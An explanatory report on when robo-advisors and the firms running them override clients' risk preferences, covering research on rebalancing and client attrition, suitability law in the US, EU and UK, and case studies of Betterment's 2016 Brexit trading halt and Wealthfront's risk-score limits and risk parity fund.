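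That is a large gain from rebalancing for portfolios with so little in stocks, and the data cover less than four years of the service. Bianchi and Brière also estimated the returns investors could have expected from the risks they took. The increase was again 2.6 points when they let expected returns vary over time, but between 0.5 and 1 point when they held them constant. The lower range is a safer guide to what an employee might gain in another period.

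### The cost of letting clients decide

Bianchi and Brière calculated what subscribers would have earned if the software had made every correction immediately. Automatic rebalancing would have added only 0.025 or 0.054 percentage points a year; their paper gives both figures. From the launch to June 2021, subscribers' portfolios grew by 12.61%, and fully automatic ones would have grown by 12.85%.

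The average effect of keeping control was small, but it varied widely among subscribers. One in twenty lost at least 2.9% a year by keeping control, while one in twenty gained at least 1.3%. Age, sex and wealth explained little of this variation. Market conditions mattered more for whether subscribers acted on alerts. Subscribers rebalanced after 48% of alerts in ordinary periods but after only 22.5% in the falling markets of late 2018 and early 2020.

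So clients overruled the adviser most when an adviser would most want them to follow its advice, but doing so cost them little on average. One reason is that they held few stocks. Suppose an employee has €10,000, with 22% in stocks, and stocks fall by 30%. Restoring the target means buying about €515 of stocks. If the employee ignores the alert and stocks then rise by 20%, the missed gain is about €100. For an investor with 60% in stocks, as in the earlier examples, it would be about €150. Selling everything in a panic would cost far more than either, but an employee who ignores an alert keeps the stocks they already have.

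About 85% of subscribers who rebalanced followed the software's proposal, and this share did not change significantly when markets fell. The lower response in falling markets therefore seems to come more from clients avoiding the decision than from frightened clients rejecting the advice. A fully automatic service would have bought stocks for all of these clients. Some would have been grateful and others alarmed, and the firm cannot tell which from their failure to respond.

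Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* concludes that automation works best as a partnership with the client. The returns do not show this, since they were slightly higher under full automation. The argument for partnership is that people may be more willing to join a service that leaves them in control, and may learn from using it. Bianchi and Brière consider both effects plausible, but they had no fully automatic service to compare sign-ups with, and they did not measure learning.

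### How American clients react to losses

Clients can also overrule an automatic service by leaving it. The best evidence comes from Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, a large American hybrid service in which software manages the portfolio and a human adviser deals with the client. Once the client agrees to a plan, trading is automatic.

The service often changed new clients' portfolios substantially. Rossi and Utkus (2020), in *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, studied more than 80,000 people who had previously managed their own investments. The average stock share rose from about 5% to almost 50% among those who had held less than 10% in stocks, and fell from about 95% to 70% among those who had held more than 90%. Sharpe ratios improved on average because risk fell, while average returns barely changed. Rossi and Utkus disclose that Utkus worked for Vanguard until 2020 and that Rossi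 is an unpaid consultant there.

Inferring γ from past portfolios would suggest that the service overrode many of these people's preferences, but they had asked for advice and accepted the plan, and some had probably left money in cash out of neglect. There is more reason to doubt that the new portfolios closely reflected individual preferences. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, examined the same kind of records and found that most clients ended up on two of the five available investment paths. Age and market movements explained most of the differences in their returns. Greig and colleagues conclude that risk preferences unrelated to age probably played a minor role in the software's choice of portfolio.

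Greig and colleagues then looked at which clients left. New clients with larger accounts received a dedicated human adviser according to who was free for an appointment, which comes close to random assignment. The researchers divided the advisers into two groups by how many of their other clients had stayed. These are the shares of clients who quit in an average month:

| | Average return since joining was positive | Average return since joining was negative |
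|---|---|---|
| Adviser with high client retention | 0.33% | 0.43% |
| Adviser with low client retention | 0.44% | 0.62% |

Losses made clients of both groups more likely to leave, but more than 99% stayed from one month to the next. When the researchers looked only at the previous month's return, a loss did not change the quit rate for clients of the high-retention advisers, but raised it from 0.45% to 0.58% for clients of the others.

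Advisers who kept more clients spent more time with them, 133 minutes a year compared with 115 for other advisers, and most of the extra time came from meetings the adviser had arranged. These advisers had more contact with clients than the others did in good markets and less in bad ones. Greig and colleagues infer that reassurance works better before a loss than after it. But meeting schedules were not randomly assigned, so the advisers who kept more clients may also have been better at explaining the service.

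Clients of both kinds logged in less often when markets were down, a pattern economists call the ostrich effect. This supports the view that the French subscribers' silence in falling markets was partly avoidance. A robo-advisor may therefore lose contact with frightened clients just when it needs to know whether their circumstances have changed.

### Does a human reduce algorithm aversion?

Clients tend to lose trust in software faster than in a human. This is part of what psychologists call algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement. People have shown it in forecasting tasks even when they could see that the software was more accurate.

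*Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the Vanguard research, interpreted the effect of human advisers in terms of clients' aversion to algorithms. It divided this aversion into three parts: a continuing dislike of dealing with software, pessimism about its returns, and uncertainty about them. In the model, clients learn about the software from their returns, and a loss changes their opinion more if they were uncertain to begin with.

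*Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors* (Rossi, 2023) reports that a bad month in the market raised the monthly quit rate by 0.136 percentage points among clients of low-retention advisers, but by only 0.013 points, about 90% less, among clients of high-retention advisers. In the model, this smaller rise reflects reduced uncertainty. In good markets, clients of high-retention advisers were 23% less likely to quit, which could come from less dislike or less pessimism. Long-standing clients should have outgrown any initial pessimism, yet they showed a similar difference of 21%, so Rossi and the other researchers thought dislike mattered more.

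The calculation is ingenious, but it doesn't show that the clients were averse to software. Everyone in the study had a human adviser, so the study compares better advisers with worse ones. Good human contact might keep clients just as well if another person, rather than software, managed the portfolio. The 2025 version acknowledges this possibility and no longer has algorithm aversion in its title. It also estimates that high-retention advisers are worth 0.26% of client assets to the firm, so Vanguard benefits from keeping clients whether or not staying is best for them.

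Direct comparisons of human and AI advisers give mixed results. In three experiments with 1,176 participants and real payments, *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found that people followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were more satisfied with them. But when people could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. The preference for the AI's advice also weakened after people saw some investment outcomes. The results suggest that people may avoid an automated adviser they have not tried but still accept its advice once they have read it.

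In a field experiment, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*) found that human involvement made AI-based advice more appealing mainly because it acted as an emotional cue. If clients relax because a human's name is on the advice, a firm could use that name to get them to accept an override, even if the human has no power to question it. Their acceptance would then be weak evidence that the advice was right for them.

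Giving people some control is another way to reduce their aversion to algorithms. Bianchi and Brière cite experiments in which participants were more willing to rely on imperfect software if they could adjust its answers, even slightly. But in the British experiment, the right to overrule the adviser did not raise participation. The alternative there was to invest without help, which is a more realistic comparison for people who cannot afford a human adviser.

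### Departures from the level of risk a client wants

Human advisers also depart from their clients' wishes, sometimes without meaning to. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) asked professional advisers to recommend portfolios for clients described to them, and found that the recommendations strongly reflected the advisers' own portfolios. The tendency was weaker among older and more experienced advisers. Lambrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which human advisers delivered a different level of risk from the one their clients had requested. So when a robo-advisor departs from a client's stated preference, a human adviser might not have followed it either.

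A client's stated preference can depend partly on the design of the questionnaire. In a 2025 trial with 10,000 investors at a Chinese robo-advisor, *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs* (2026) found that reversing the order of the answers changed clients' risk scores and their investments. One sample question asked for the largest tolerable loss in a year, with options that ran either from 10% to 40% or from 40% to 10%. An adviser that departs slightly from such a score may be correcting for the order of the options. The firm could reduce the problem more openly by varying the order and asking again when the answers disagree.

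Clients may also resist some departures more than others. In a student dissertation with 384 participants, Roberts found that people gave more weight to advice to invest less than they had planned than to advice to invest more. An adviser trying to keep a nervous client in stocks would be giving the kind of advice that carried less weight. *Augmenting Investment Decisions with Robo-Advice* (Brière and Bianchi, 2022), an earlier version of the French study, offers some contrary evidence, finding that employees were more likely to accept a recommendation when it differed substantially from their current portfolio. People may find it easier to give up a savings plan they have neglected for years than a decision they have just made out of fear.

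In the British market and the French savings plans, clients could reject any recommendation. At Vanguard, according to Rossi and Utkus, the human adviser could change the plan to suit a client's wishes, but only within standard limits set before the client joined. A client who wanted a portfolio outside those limits could accept the nearest one on offer or manage the money alone.

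## What the law asks of an automated adviser

The law determines whether a firm may limit clients' choices as Vanguard does, and what it may do when a client wants to sell their stocks. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, the firm is responsible for what its software does, and its advice must fit both the client's goals and their willingness to bear risk. A higher expected return alone therefore does not justify a riskier portfolio than the client will accept. The rules are harder to apply when a client's long-term goals and new caution call for different portfolios.

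### The American fiduciary duty

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes investment advisers fiduciaries but does not define their duty to act in clients' best interest. *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) explains how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) understands this duty and confirms that robo-advisors owe it just as human advisers do.

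The duty of care requires suitable advice based on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. The duty of loyalty forbids the firm to put its own interests ahead of the client's and requires it to disclose all material facts about the relationship. The SEC adds that an adviser must adopt the client's "goals, objectives, or ends", a phrase it borrows from a legal scholar.

Both sides of the dispute over recessions could appeal to that phrase. A client who wants fewer stocks can say that safety is now one of their goals. A firm that wants to keep the client invested can point to the retirement income the client said they needed. But the firm must also reasonably believe that its advice is in the client's best interest, which involves considering whether the client is able and willing to bear the risks. A recent request to sell is strong evidence that the client is unwilling.

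At a minimum, the firm has to ask a retail client about their financial situation, financial sophistication, investment experience and goals. That list does not include attitude to risk, although a firm could hardly judge a client's willingness to take risk without asking about it. The firm can generally rely on what clients tell it about their finances. The SEC does not say the same about what clients report feeling, so it leaves open how much weight a firm should give to an answer given in a panic.

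A firm that has a continuing relationship with a client generally has to update the client's profile, especially when it learns of a change such as retirement or divorce. The SEC sets no fixed interval for these updates, but it treats the frequency of monitoring as a material fact, including whether the firm will review the account after market events. A firm that decided to contact clients less often in bad markets, an idea Capponi and colleagues raise for later work, would have to disclose this and obtain informed consent.

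A firm and its client can shape their relationship by agreement, but the client cannot waive the fiduciary duty. Broad advance releases tend to fail because the client cannot foresee how the adviser might use them, according to a standard legal text that the SEC quotes. Consent to a specified type of conduct is sounder because the client can assess a definite risk. The text is about disloyal advisers, but its reasoning also applies to an Odysseus-style agreement made in good times. The client can assess a clause under which the firm waits three days before selling most of the client's stocks, but not one that lets the firm ignore requests whenever it thinks best. Even with valid consent, the firm must act in the client's best interest.

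The SEC can prove a breach of one of the Act's main provisions by showing negligence, so good intentions are a limited defence. Under a 1979 Supreme Court decision, clients can use the Act to cancel an advisory contract and recover fees, but not to claim damages for investment losses. They have to seek such damages under state law or the contract.

### Restrictions that clients can impose

A service that puts thousands of people into the same few portfolios resembles an investment fund, and funds must register and follow much stricter rules. Many robo-advisors avoid this by following Rule 3a-4, a safe harbour for services that treat clients individually. To qualify, a firm must meet the conditions in *Status of investment advisory programs*, the rule's text in the government's online eCFR. It must contact each client at least once a year about changes in their finances, objectives or restrictions,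 and remind them every quarter to report such changes. It must also let clients withdraw their cash or securities and impose reasonable restrictions on the account.

Firms must ask clients again at least once a year, but a year is much longer than the four months that Capponi and colleagues' formula recommends for a typical client.

A restriction can name types of securities the firm should not buy, or should sell if the account holds them. When the SEC adopted the rule in 1997, it decided that a restriction is not unreasonable simply because it could affect the account's performance. A firm therefore can't reject one merely because its model predicts a lower return. It can reject a restriction that clearly conflicts with its investment strategy or the client's stated objective, or one that the client changes too often. It must then tell the client and let them restate the request before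 removing them from the service.

The SEC did not give clients a general right to direct the account. An earlier draft required firms to follow the client's "instructions", and the final rule replaced that word with "restrictions". A client can tell the firm not to hold oil companies but cannot make it buy a particular bond. A client who wants no stocks in a portfolio designed to hold 60% stocks is probably asking for a different service, which the firm may decline to provide. The client can always withdraw the money.

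### Staff guidance and what examiners found

In 2017, SEC staff issued guidance on how robo-advisors can meet their existing duties. The guidance does not have the force of a rule. *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a collection of documents from the law firm Morgan Lewis, reprints it in full.

The guidance suggests that questionnaires alert clients to contradictory answers or flag the answers for the firm to follow up, such as when a client asks for a conservative strategy but wants to invest mainly in high-yield bonds, which are relatively risky. If a client moves a slider to a portfolio that the firm thinks is unsuitable, staff proposed that the firm explain, perhaps in a pop-up box, why another portfolio may fit the client's goals better, but they did not suggest that it block the change.

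Firms should also consider describing in advance any circumstances in which they might override the algorithm, such as by halting trading in stressed markets. Such an override may or may not go against what a client wants. A frightened client may welcome a halt to routine rebalancing, but a halt that blocks the client's own request to sell overrides the client as well as the software. A firm that discloses only that it "may halt trading" leaves clients unsure which kind of halt it means.

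The SEC later examined how firms were meeting their duties. According to Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021), nearly all the examined advisers received a letter listing deficiencies. Many had not tested whether their software's advice matched clients' objectives. Some relied on questionnaires with very few data points or did not periodically ask clients whether their circumstances had changed.

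Several findings concern clients who disagree with the software. Some firms did not let clients impose reasonable restrictions, or made those who wanted one choose a different model portfolio. Others warned of negative consequences without explaining them. A few restricted withdrawals. More than half of the firms had contract terms that appeared to limit their liability in ways that could conflict with their fiduciary duty. The SEC had written in 2019 that few, if any, such terms would be acceptable in a retail contract if they purported to remove rights that the client cannot waive. A firm that overrides a client therefore cannot expect a disclaimer to protect it.

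Examiners also described better practice. Some firms tested their algorithms at least quarterly, and most limited who could change the code and told compliance staff in advance about substantive changes or overrides. These checks show whether software works as its designers intended, but not whether it should be designed to resist clients.

### The withdrawn rule on predictive data analytics

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the rule aimed to stop firms from using such technology to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investors. Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise the effect of such conflicts of interest, whereas under the existing duty they can often disclose a conflict and obtain consent.

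The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, objected to the "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens" of the SEC's proposed rule on conflicts of interest in the use of predictive data analytics, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. Its *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the agency does not intend to issue a final rule and would start any future attempt with a new proposal.

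The rule would have done little about the dilemma in Capponi and colleagues' model. It targeted firms that profit from steering clients, as the SEC found Schwab had done with cash. A firm that kept a frightened client in stocks for the client's own good, and earned the same fee either way, would probably have had no conflict of interest to eliminate.

### Suitability in the European Union

The EU's main law on investment services is MiFID II, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, issues guidelines on how to apply it. According to ESMA (2022), a firm must make suitable recommendations when it gives advice and suitable decisions when it manages a client's portfolio.

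Under Article 54 of the supplementary regulation, an investment must meet the client's objectives, including their risk tolerance. The client must also be able to bear the risk financially and have the knowledge and experience to understand it. Because risk tolerance is part of the client's objectives, a firm cannot treat it as a separate preference to weigh against them. If no investment on offer meets these requirements, the firm must not recommend anything or trade.

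Under the same article, using an automated system does not reduce a firm's responsibility for the assessment. A firm cannot blame an unsuitable portfolio on its algorithm or on the company that supplied it.

ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) apply these duties to robo-advice, among other services. Firms should check clients' answers for consistency and not rely too heavily on clients' self-assessments. They should also not encourage clients to change their profiles just to make a product appear suitable. The guidelines have applied since October 2023. National regulators must declare whether they comply, and Ireland does, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA publishes translations for Guidelines on MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023).

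In a May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, ESMA said that a firm's management is responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The EU's AI Act adds few requirements for most robo-advisors. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice. The Act does ban manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and it requires chatbots to make clear that the user is dealing with AI. A simple program that adds up questionnaire scores by fixed rules may not count as an AI system under the Act.

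### Good outcomes in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept a similar suitability test when it left the EU. Since July 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) Consumer Duty has also required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives.

The duty would give only limited support to a firm that argued that selling after a fall is a foreseeable harm. It concerns harm that the firm causes, and the FCA accepts that investors can lose money on risks they understood and chose to take. Firms must not put unreasonable barriers in the way of customers who want to switch or leave. The FCA accepts some friction, such as an extra screen that helps a customer understand a decision, but a screen meant to make the customer give up would be an unreasonable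 barrier.

Targeted support, a newer service that the FCA scheduled to start in April 2026, falls between general information and personal advice. An authorised firm can suggest a course of action to a group of people with similar characteristics without assessing each person fully. For example, it could suggest investing to people with large cash savings that they don't plan to spend soon. The suggestion does not authorise the firm to trade, and a robo-advisor that manages accounts must still meet the full suitability test.

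### A moderate client after a 20% fall

Suppose a client's account holds 100,000 in local currency, with 60% in stocks and the rest in bonds. The software scored the client as moderate, and the client hopes to have 150,000 in 15 years. Stocks then fall by 20% while bonds hold their price, so the account drops to 88,000. The client asks to move to the firm's low-risk portfolio, which holds 20% in stocks. To comply, the firm would sell 30,400 of the remaining 48,000 in stocks.

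None of the three systems has a rule for exactly this request. The table shows the most plausible reading of the rules for an account that the firm manages for the client.

| Response | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply at once | Permitted if the firm reasonably believes the new portfolio is in the client's best interest | Permitted if the new portfolio is suitable on an updated profile | As in the EU, with attention to foreseeable harm |
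| Warn, then comply | Permitted, and closest to the staff guidance | Permitted if the warning is fair and clear | Permitted if the warning helps the client decide |
| Delay | Needs clear disclosure and specific consent, beyond normal processing time | Needs clear terms and a reason that serves the client | Permitted briefly to aid understanding, barred as an unreasonable barrier |
| Refuse openly | Permitted if the request falls outside the agreed service and the client can leave | Permitted, but the firm cannot keep managing an unsuitable portfolio | As in the EU, with no unreasonable barrier to leaving |
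| Quietly stay invested | Barred | Barred | Barred |

Warning the client and then complying is the safest course in all three places. A good warning would explain how the request affects progress toward the client's target. Using Capponi and colleagues' figures for periods of growth, the low-risk portfolio has an expected return of about 2.8% a year, which would turn 88,000 into about 134,000 after 15 years. With 60% in stocks, the expected return is about 5.5% a year, which would produce about 195,000. Reaching 150,000 requires about 3.6% a year, or roughly 32% in stocks.

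So the request and the target conflict, but the firm has other ways to respond than keeping the original portfolio. It could offer a portfolio with 32% in stocks, or ask whether the client would rather save more or accept a lower target. The firm would struggle to justify keeping 60% in stocks by the target alone, since the client can probably reach it with about half as much. If the client has lost their job, the firm should also reconsider whether they could afford the possible losses with even 32% in stocks.

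A delay exposes the client to further losses. If stocks fall another 10% while the firm waits, the 30,400 the client wanted to sell loses 3,040. A client who had agreed to a three-day wait knew about this risk, but one who had not could reasonably ask the firm to cover the loss. In Britain, the second client could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

An open refusal can be legitimate when a firm does not offer what the client wants, and a contract can set a limit such as the one-level rule at E-Trade and Wells Fargo. But once the client has asked for much less risk, the firm knows that the current portfolio may exceed their tolerance. It cannot carry on as before, and should offer the nearest suitable portfolio or help the client leave.

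Quietly staying invested is different because the client believes that the firm has acted. The silence breaches the American duty to disclose material facts, the EU duty to act honestly and fairly, and the British duty of good faith. A later rise in stocks would reduce the client's loss but not make the concealment lawful. In the EU, the client might notice the account's value, because a portfolio manager must tell retail clients by the end of the business day on which their portfolio's loss since the start of the reporting period reaches 10%.

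If the firm only gives advice, the client decides whether to stay invested. The firm may recommend staying at 60% if it reasonably believes this is suitable. Under British guidance, an adviser whose client wants to act against a recommendation (an "insistent client") should explain the risks and keep the client's acknowledgement, preferably in the client's own words.

### Inferred preferences and the records behind an override

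The rules are least clear when the firm's evidence comes from behaviour, as with the earlier investor whose past choices implied a γ of 4 but who then asked for a portfolio that implied 8. None of the three systems ranks past choices against a client's stated request. The American duty to make a reasonable inquiry and the EU requirement to obtain information from clients both suggest asking the client, but neither forbids the firm from using what it has observed.

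If the inferred γ is higher than the stated one, the firm has a reason to question whether the client is willing to take as much risk as they say. If it is lower, acting on it exposes the client to more risk than they say they will accept, which is much harder to reconcile with a suitability test that includes risk tolerance. The firm would also have to explain its method. The 2017 staff guidance suggests that firms explain how they use any client information beyond the questionnaire. In the EU and the United Kingdom, an estimate of γ attached to a named client is personal data, so the client can ask to see it.

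American record-keeping rules cover only part of what a firm would need to defend an override. The eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers* requires advisers to keep written communications about their advice, evidence of their authority to trade, and a memorandum of each order, including any instruction they receive about a particular security. They must keep most of these records for at least five years. A client who moves a risk slider has not clearly given an instruction about a particular security, and the rule does not specifically require a record of the estimated γ, the software version or the reason for departing from the client's choice. It does require a firm to record its reasons for approving certain investments by its own staff.

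A careful firm would keep the client's exact request, the profile it held at the time, any warning it showed, and the client's reply. It would also record the estimate of γ with its margin of error, the alternatives it considered, and who approved the rule the software applied. Without the margin of error, nobody could later tell whether the firm had good evidence of a panic or merely preferred its own forecast.

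### Whether the rules should be tighter

The best evidence for supporters of tighter rules is the 2021 examination, which found deficiencies at nearly every firm examined, a sign that a general duty was not producing good practice. The British experiment suggests that many clients rarely look at their accounts, which makes consent a weak safeguard for them. A single flaw in a robo-advisor can also affect every client at once, while a human adviser's mistake usually affects fewer people.

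Dechert, a law firm that advises investment managers, argues that regulators apply rules for human advisers too rigidly to automated ones, and tend to treat the consistency and scale of automated services as a failure to give clients individual attention. It also considers some of the SEC's expectations impractical because they require close coordination between compliance staff and software developers. That objection is less convincing when the software's main purpose is to decide how to invest clients' savings, since a firm that cannot arrange for its compliance staff to understand those decisions has little justification for automating them.

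Cost is a more serious objection. A robo-advisor that charges 0.25% earns $25 a year on a $10,000 account, which would not pay for a person to review each request. Strict liability for overrides could also lead firms to carry out every panicked request immediately, without a useful warning, because that would be legally safest. Many of the failings examiners found breached existing rules, so they are better evidence for enforcement than for new duties.

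A narrow requirement would avoid most of these costs. The law could require firms to tell the client whenever the software does not carry out a request, explain why, and keep a record of both the notice and the reason. Software can do this automatically, as cheaply for a small account as for a large one. Regulators could then use these records to see how often firms override their clients and whether those clients end up better off.

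## Betterment's trading halt and Wealthfront's automatic fund purchase

Firms seldom publicise decisions that go against their clients' wishes, but three by Betterment and Wealthfront are well documented. In 2016 Betterment held back clients' orders for a morning. Wealthfront limited how often clients could change their risk level, and in 2018 it moved part of many clients' savings into a new fund of its own without changing their risk level.

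### The morning after the Brexit vote

Britain voted to leave the European Union on Thursday 23 June 2016, and the result became clear before American markets opened on Friday. Betterment managed about $4.8 billion at the time, according to Reuters' *Robo adviser Betterment suspended trading during Brexit upheaval*. American Banker reported that Betterment's staff watched overnight as American stock futures moved sharply and European markets opened in turmoil at 3 a.m. New York time.

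The New York market opened at 9:30. Betterment never trades in the first half-hour, so it would normally have started sending out clients' orders at 10:00. That morning the staff extended the wait until about 11:45, when they decided that conditions had more or less returned to normal, and the firm carried out all the orders that had built up. According to other accounts, including ThinkAdvisor's, trading resumed at noon.

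People at Betterment, not an algorithm, decided to halt trading. InvestmentNews' *Betterment's move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy* (2016) points out that people also made the decision to keep trading at rival firms, including Wealthfront, SigFig and FutureAdvisor.

Betterment emailed a short note to the financial advisers who used its institutional platform, and sent a fuller explanation after some of them asked when trading would resume. It told retail clients nothing. Its spokesman, Joe Ziemer, said retail clients relied on the firm for day-to-day investment decisions. The chief executive, Jon Stein, told CNBC that the only thing he would do differently was put a notice in the app (Shidler, 2016, *Betterment explains why its Brexit-sparked trading halt on Friday wasn't 'suspended' trading*).

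The client agreement warned that access to an account might be "limited or unavailable during periods of market volatility". But CFA Institute noted that the agreement did not specify what would cause a halt, so clients could not judge when one might begin or end.

### Whether waiting helped the clients

Betterment's stated reason for the halt was the cost of trading. Buyers of a fund offer slightly less than sellers ask, and the difference is the bid-ask spread. Dealers widen it when they are unsure what a fund is worth. Suppose a client sells $30,000 of a stock fund. The sale costs half the spread, which is $6 if the spread is 0.04% and $150 if it is 1%.

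Waiting for the spread to narrow would then save $144, but the client would keep the unwanted stocks for another hour and three quarters. At an annual volatility of 20%, stocks typically move by about 0.65% in that time, which is $196 on the $30,000 the client wants to sell. The client is as likely to gain this amount as to lose it, so the harm is the extra risk. Under the mean-variance rule, that harm is equivalent to losing only about $40, even for a client with a γ of 8 on a day three times as volatile as usual.

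By that standard, the halt served even very cautious clients if spreads were above roughly 0.3%, and harmed them if spreads were much lower. Ziemer said the firm had monitored spreads and resumed trading when they returned to acceptable levels, but he gave no figures. Wealthfront described trading that morning as orderly. SigFig's chief executive, Mike Sha, said a firm should halt trading only when trades are not going through properly, and that they had been going through properly.

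Critics worried that the halt had cost clients money, but it probably cost sellers little. According to the financial planner Michael Kitces, most of the fall came in the first half-hour, and the market was flat after that. Betterment's usual delay would have kept sellers in the market through that fall even without the halt. Kitces was more concerned that the next halt might last longer or come while prices were still moving. He also pointed out that the halt kept clients from buying at the lower price.

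Human advisers objected for a different reason. Aaron Klein, who ran the risk analysis firm Riskalyze, thought a paternalistic approach was defensible for retail clients, who had hired Betterment to manage their money. But advisers on the institutional platform had hired it to carry out their own decisions, and Klein thought the halt had broken some of their trust. Vanguard, by contrast, required clients to call an adviser before trading but made the trade if a rattled client insisted.

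Whether Betterment overrode a risk preference depends partly on which of its reasons for halting trading one accepts. An adviser that waits for a better price is still carrying out the client's order, but one that waits for the client to calm down is resisting it. Stein gave both reasons on television, saying that the halt protected long-term investors from volatility and bad execution. The halt did little to change anyone's mind, because retail clients did not know about it, and the firm then carried out the waiting orders.

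For those two hours, though, clients who had asked for less risk still had their old level of risk, so the halt briefly overrode their preferences. Preparing to wait was reasonable given what the firm knew overnight, but it was unreasonable not to tell retail clients. A message would have cost almost nothing and would have let them say whether they preferred to pay the wider spread.

Betterment (2026) still gives clients limited control over the timing of trades, and a committee oversees how the firm executes them. Even in its newer self-directed accounts, where clients choose their own stocks and funds, the firm keeps some discretion over the price and timing of orders. Clients with managed portfolios can reject the recommended mix of stocks and bonds, and for certain goals the software notifies them if it rates their choice as too aggressive or too conservative.

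### One change of risk score a month

Wealthfront gives each client a risk score from 0.5 to 10. In *The Right and Wrong Reasons to Change Your Risk Tolerance* (2014), Wealthfront co-founder Andy Rachleff wrote that the software let clients change their score once a month. The firm encouraged people who attempted more than three changes in a year to try another investment manager, because they were unlikely to be happy with its approach of rebalancing through volatile markets.

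Rachleff supported the policy with the firm's own data. Clients raised their scores more often in months when the market did well and lowered them more often when it did badly. The relationship was statistically significant, although few clients made such changes. Capponi and colleagues treat this pattern as bias and expect less frequent contact to reduce it.

But the limit applied to the number of changes, not their size, so a frightened client could use the month's one change to go from a high score to a very low one. If the client regretted it a week later, the limit would delay their return to stocks. The limit was better suited to stopping people who moved in and out repeatedly. The one-level rule at E-Trade and Wells Fargo instead limits how far a client can move.

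Wealthfront lists a large fall in a client's liquid wealth as a good reason to change a score, and a fall in the market as a bad one. These conflict when a client has most of their savings in stocks, because a crash also greatly reduces their liquid wealth. The client in the earlier example who needed money for a house would have had a good reason to lower the score, even though the market was the cause.

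The limit overrode some stated preferences, since a client who asked for a second change in the same month had to keep a level of risk they no longer wanted. The override was fairly mild, because the firm had announced the rule and the client could still withdraw the money. The firm also lost fees by suggesting that restless clients leave, so the policy seems unlikely to have been self-serving.

The monthly limit may no longer apply. Wealthfront's *How do I change my risk level for my Automated Investing Account?* gives instructions for changing the risk score and mentions no limit. In March 2026 Wealthfront still discouraged frequent changes, and called changing a score because of market performance a form of market timing, but it gave no maximum. Other firms do limit changes. Revolut, a financial app, lets clients of its robo-advisor change their model portfolio only once a month, and only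 to one with less risk than Revolut recommended.

Even without a limit on changes, a portfolio may take time to reach its new level of risk. According to Wealthfront's *What happens when you change the allocation or risk score*, a taxable account can differ from its new target "for an extended period of time", because the software avoids selling investments whose gains would be taxed. A client who lowers the score could therefore hold too much in stocks for far longer than Betterment's clients did in 2016. The delay saves tax, but a client worried about a crash might prefer to pay the tax and sell.

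### How risk parity works

Risk parity divides a portfolio by risk, rather than by money as is conventional, so that each asset contributes equally to the portfolio's volatility. The resulting mix usually consists mostly of bonds and is too safe to earn much, so the strategy uses borrowed money to raise the volatility to a chosen level.

Wealthfront's *Risk Parity Whitepaper* gives an example in which stocks have a volatility of 15%, bonds have a volatility of 5%, and the correlation between them is −0.5, meaning that bonds tend to rise when stocks fall. A portfolio with 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds has a volatility of 8.2%. Stocks contribute 8.8 percentage points to that figure, and bonds reduce it by 0.6.

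With two assets, the contributions are equal when

share of stocks × volatility of stocks = share of bonds × volatility of bonds.

Stocks are three times as volatile as bonds here, so the portfolio holds 25% in stocks and 75% in bonds. Its volatility is 3.75%. Wealthfront printed 4.1%, which does not follow from its inputs. To match the conventional portfolio's 8.2%, the investor has to hold 2.18 times as much of both. Someone with $100,000 would borrow about $118,000 and hold roughly $55,000 in stocks and $164,000 in bonds.

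This method needs estimates of volatility and correlation but not of expected returns, which are much harder to estimate. Because it ignores expected returns, it can put a lot of borrowed money into assets that are likely to earn little. Early Retirement Now's *How to “Lie” with Personal Finance* (2026) criticizes it for this and argues that competent managers weigh estimates of both risk and return.

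The two portfolios in the example have the same volatility only while bonds offset stocks. If the correlation between stocks and bonds rises from −0.5 to +0.5, the conventional portfolio's volatility rises to 10.1% and the risk parity portfolio's to 14.2%. If stocks then fall by 20% and bonds by 10%, the conventional investor loses $16,000 and the risk parity investor loses about $27,000, before borrowing costs. A risk parity manager would update the estimates and borrow less, but only after some of the losses had occurred.

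### Moving clients into the fund

On 22 February 2018 Wealthfront (2018) announced the Wealthfront Risk Parity Fund, with a strategy modelled on a fund run by the hedge fund firm Bridgewater, which required at least $100 million from each investor. Wealthfront would put up to 20% of each taxable account worth $100,000 or more into the fund. In its launch post, Wealthfront gave clients two weeks to opt out.

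Wealthfront expected the fund to raise a client's return by up to 0.25% a year after fees and before tax, or $250 on a $100,000 account. To add that much, the fund had to earn about 1.25 percentage points a year more than the investments it replaced, because it would hold at most 20% of the account. The estimate came from a backtest, a calculation of how the strategy would have performed from June 1996 to September 2017. In the backtest, the strategy returned 11.3% a year, and its Sharpe ratio was 18% higher than that of a portfolio with 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds.

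Wealthfront warned readers to take comparisons between the backtest and real funds with "perhaps even a hill" of salt. The backtest left out trading costs and assumed that banks would always have been willing to lend. Even a perfect backtest would have been too short to confirm such a small advantage. If the fund's annual return typically differs by 8 percentage points from that of the investments it replaces, the average difference over 21 years is uncertain by about 1.7 points, more than the 1.25 points the fund needed.

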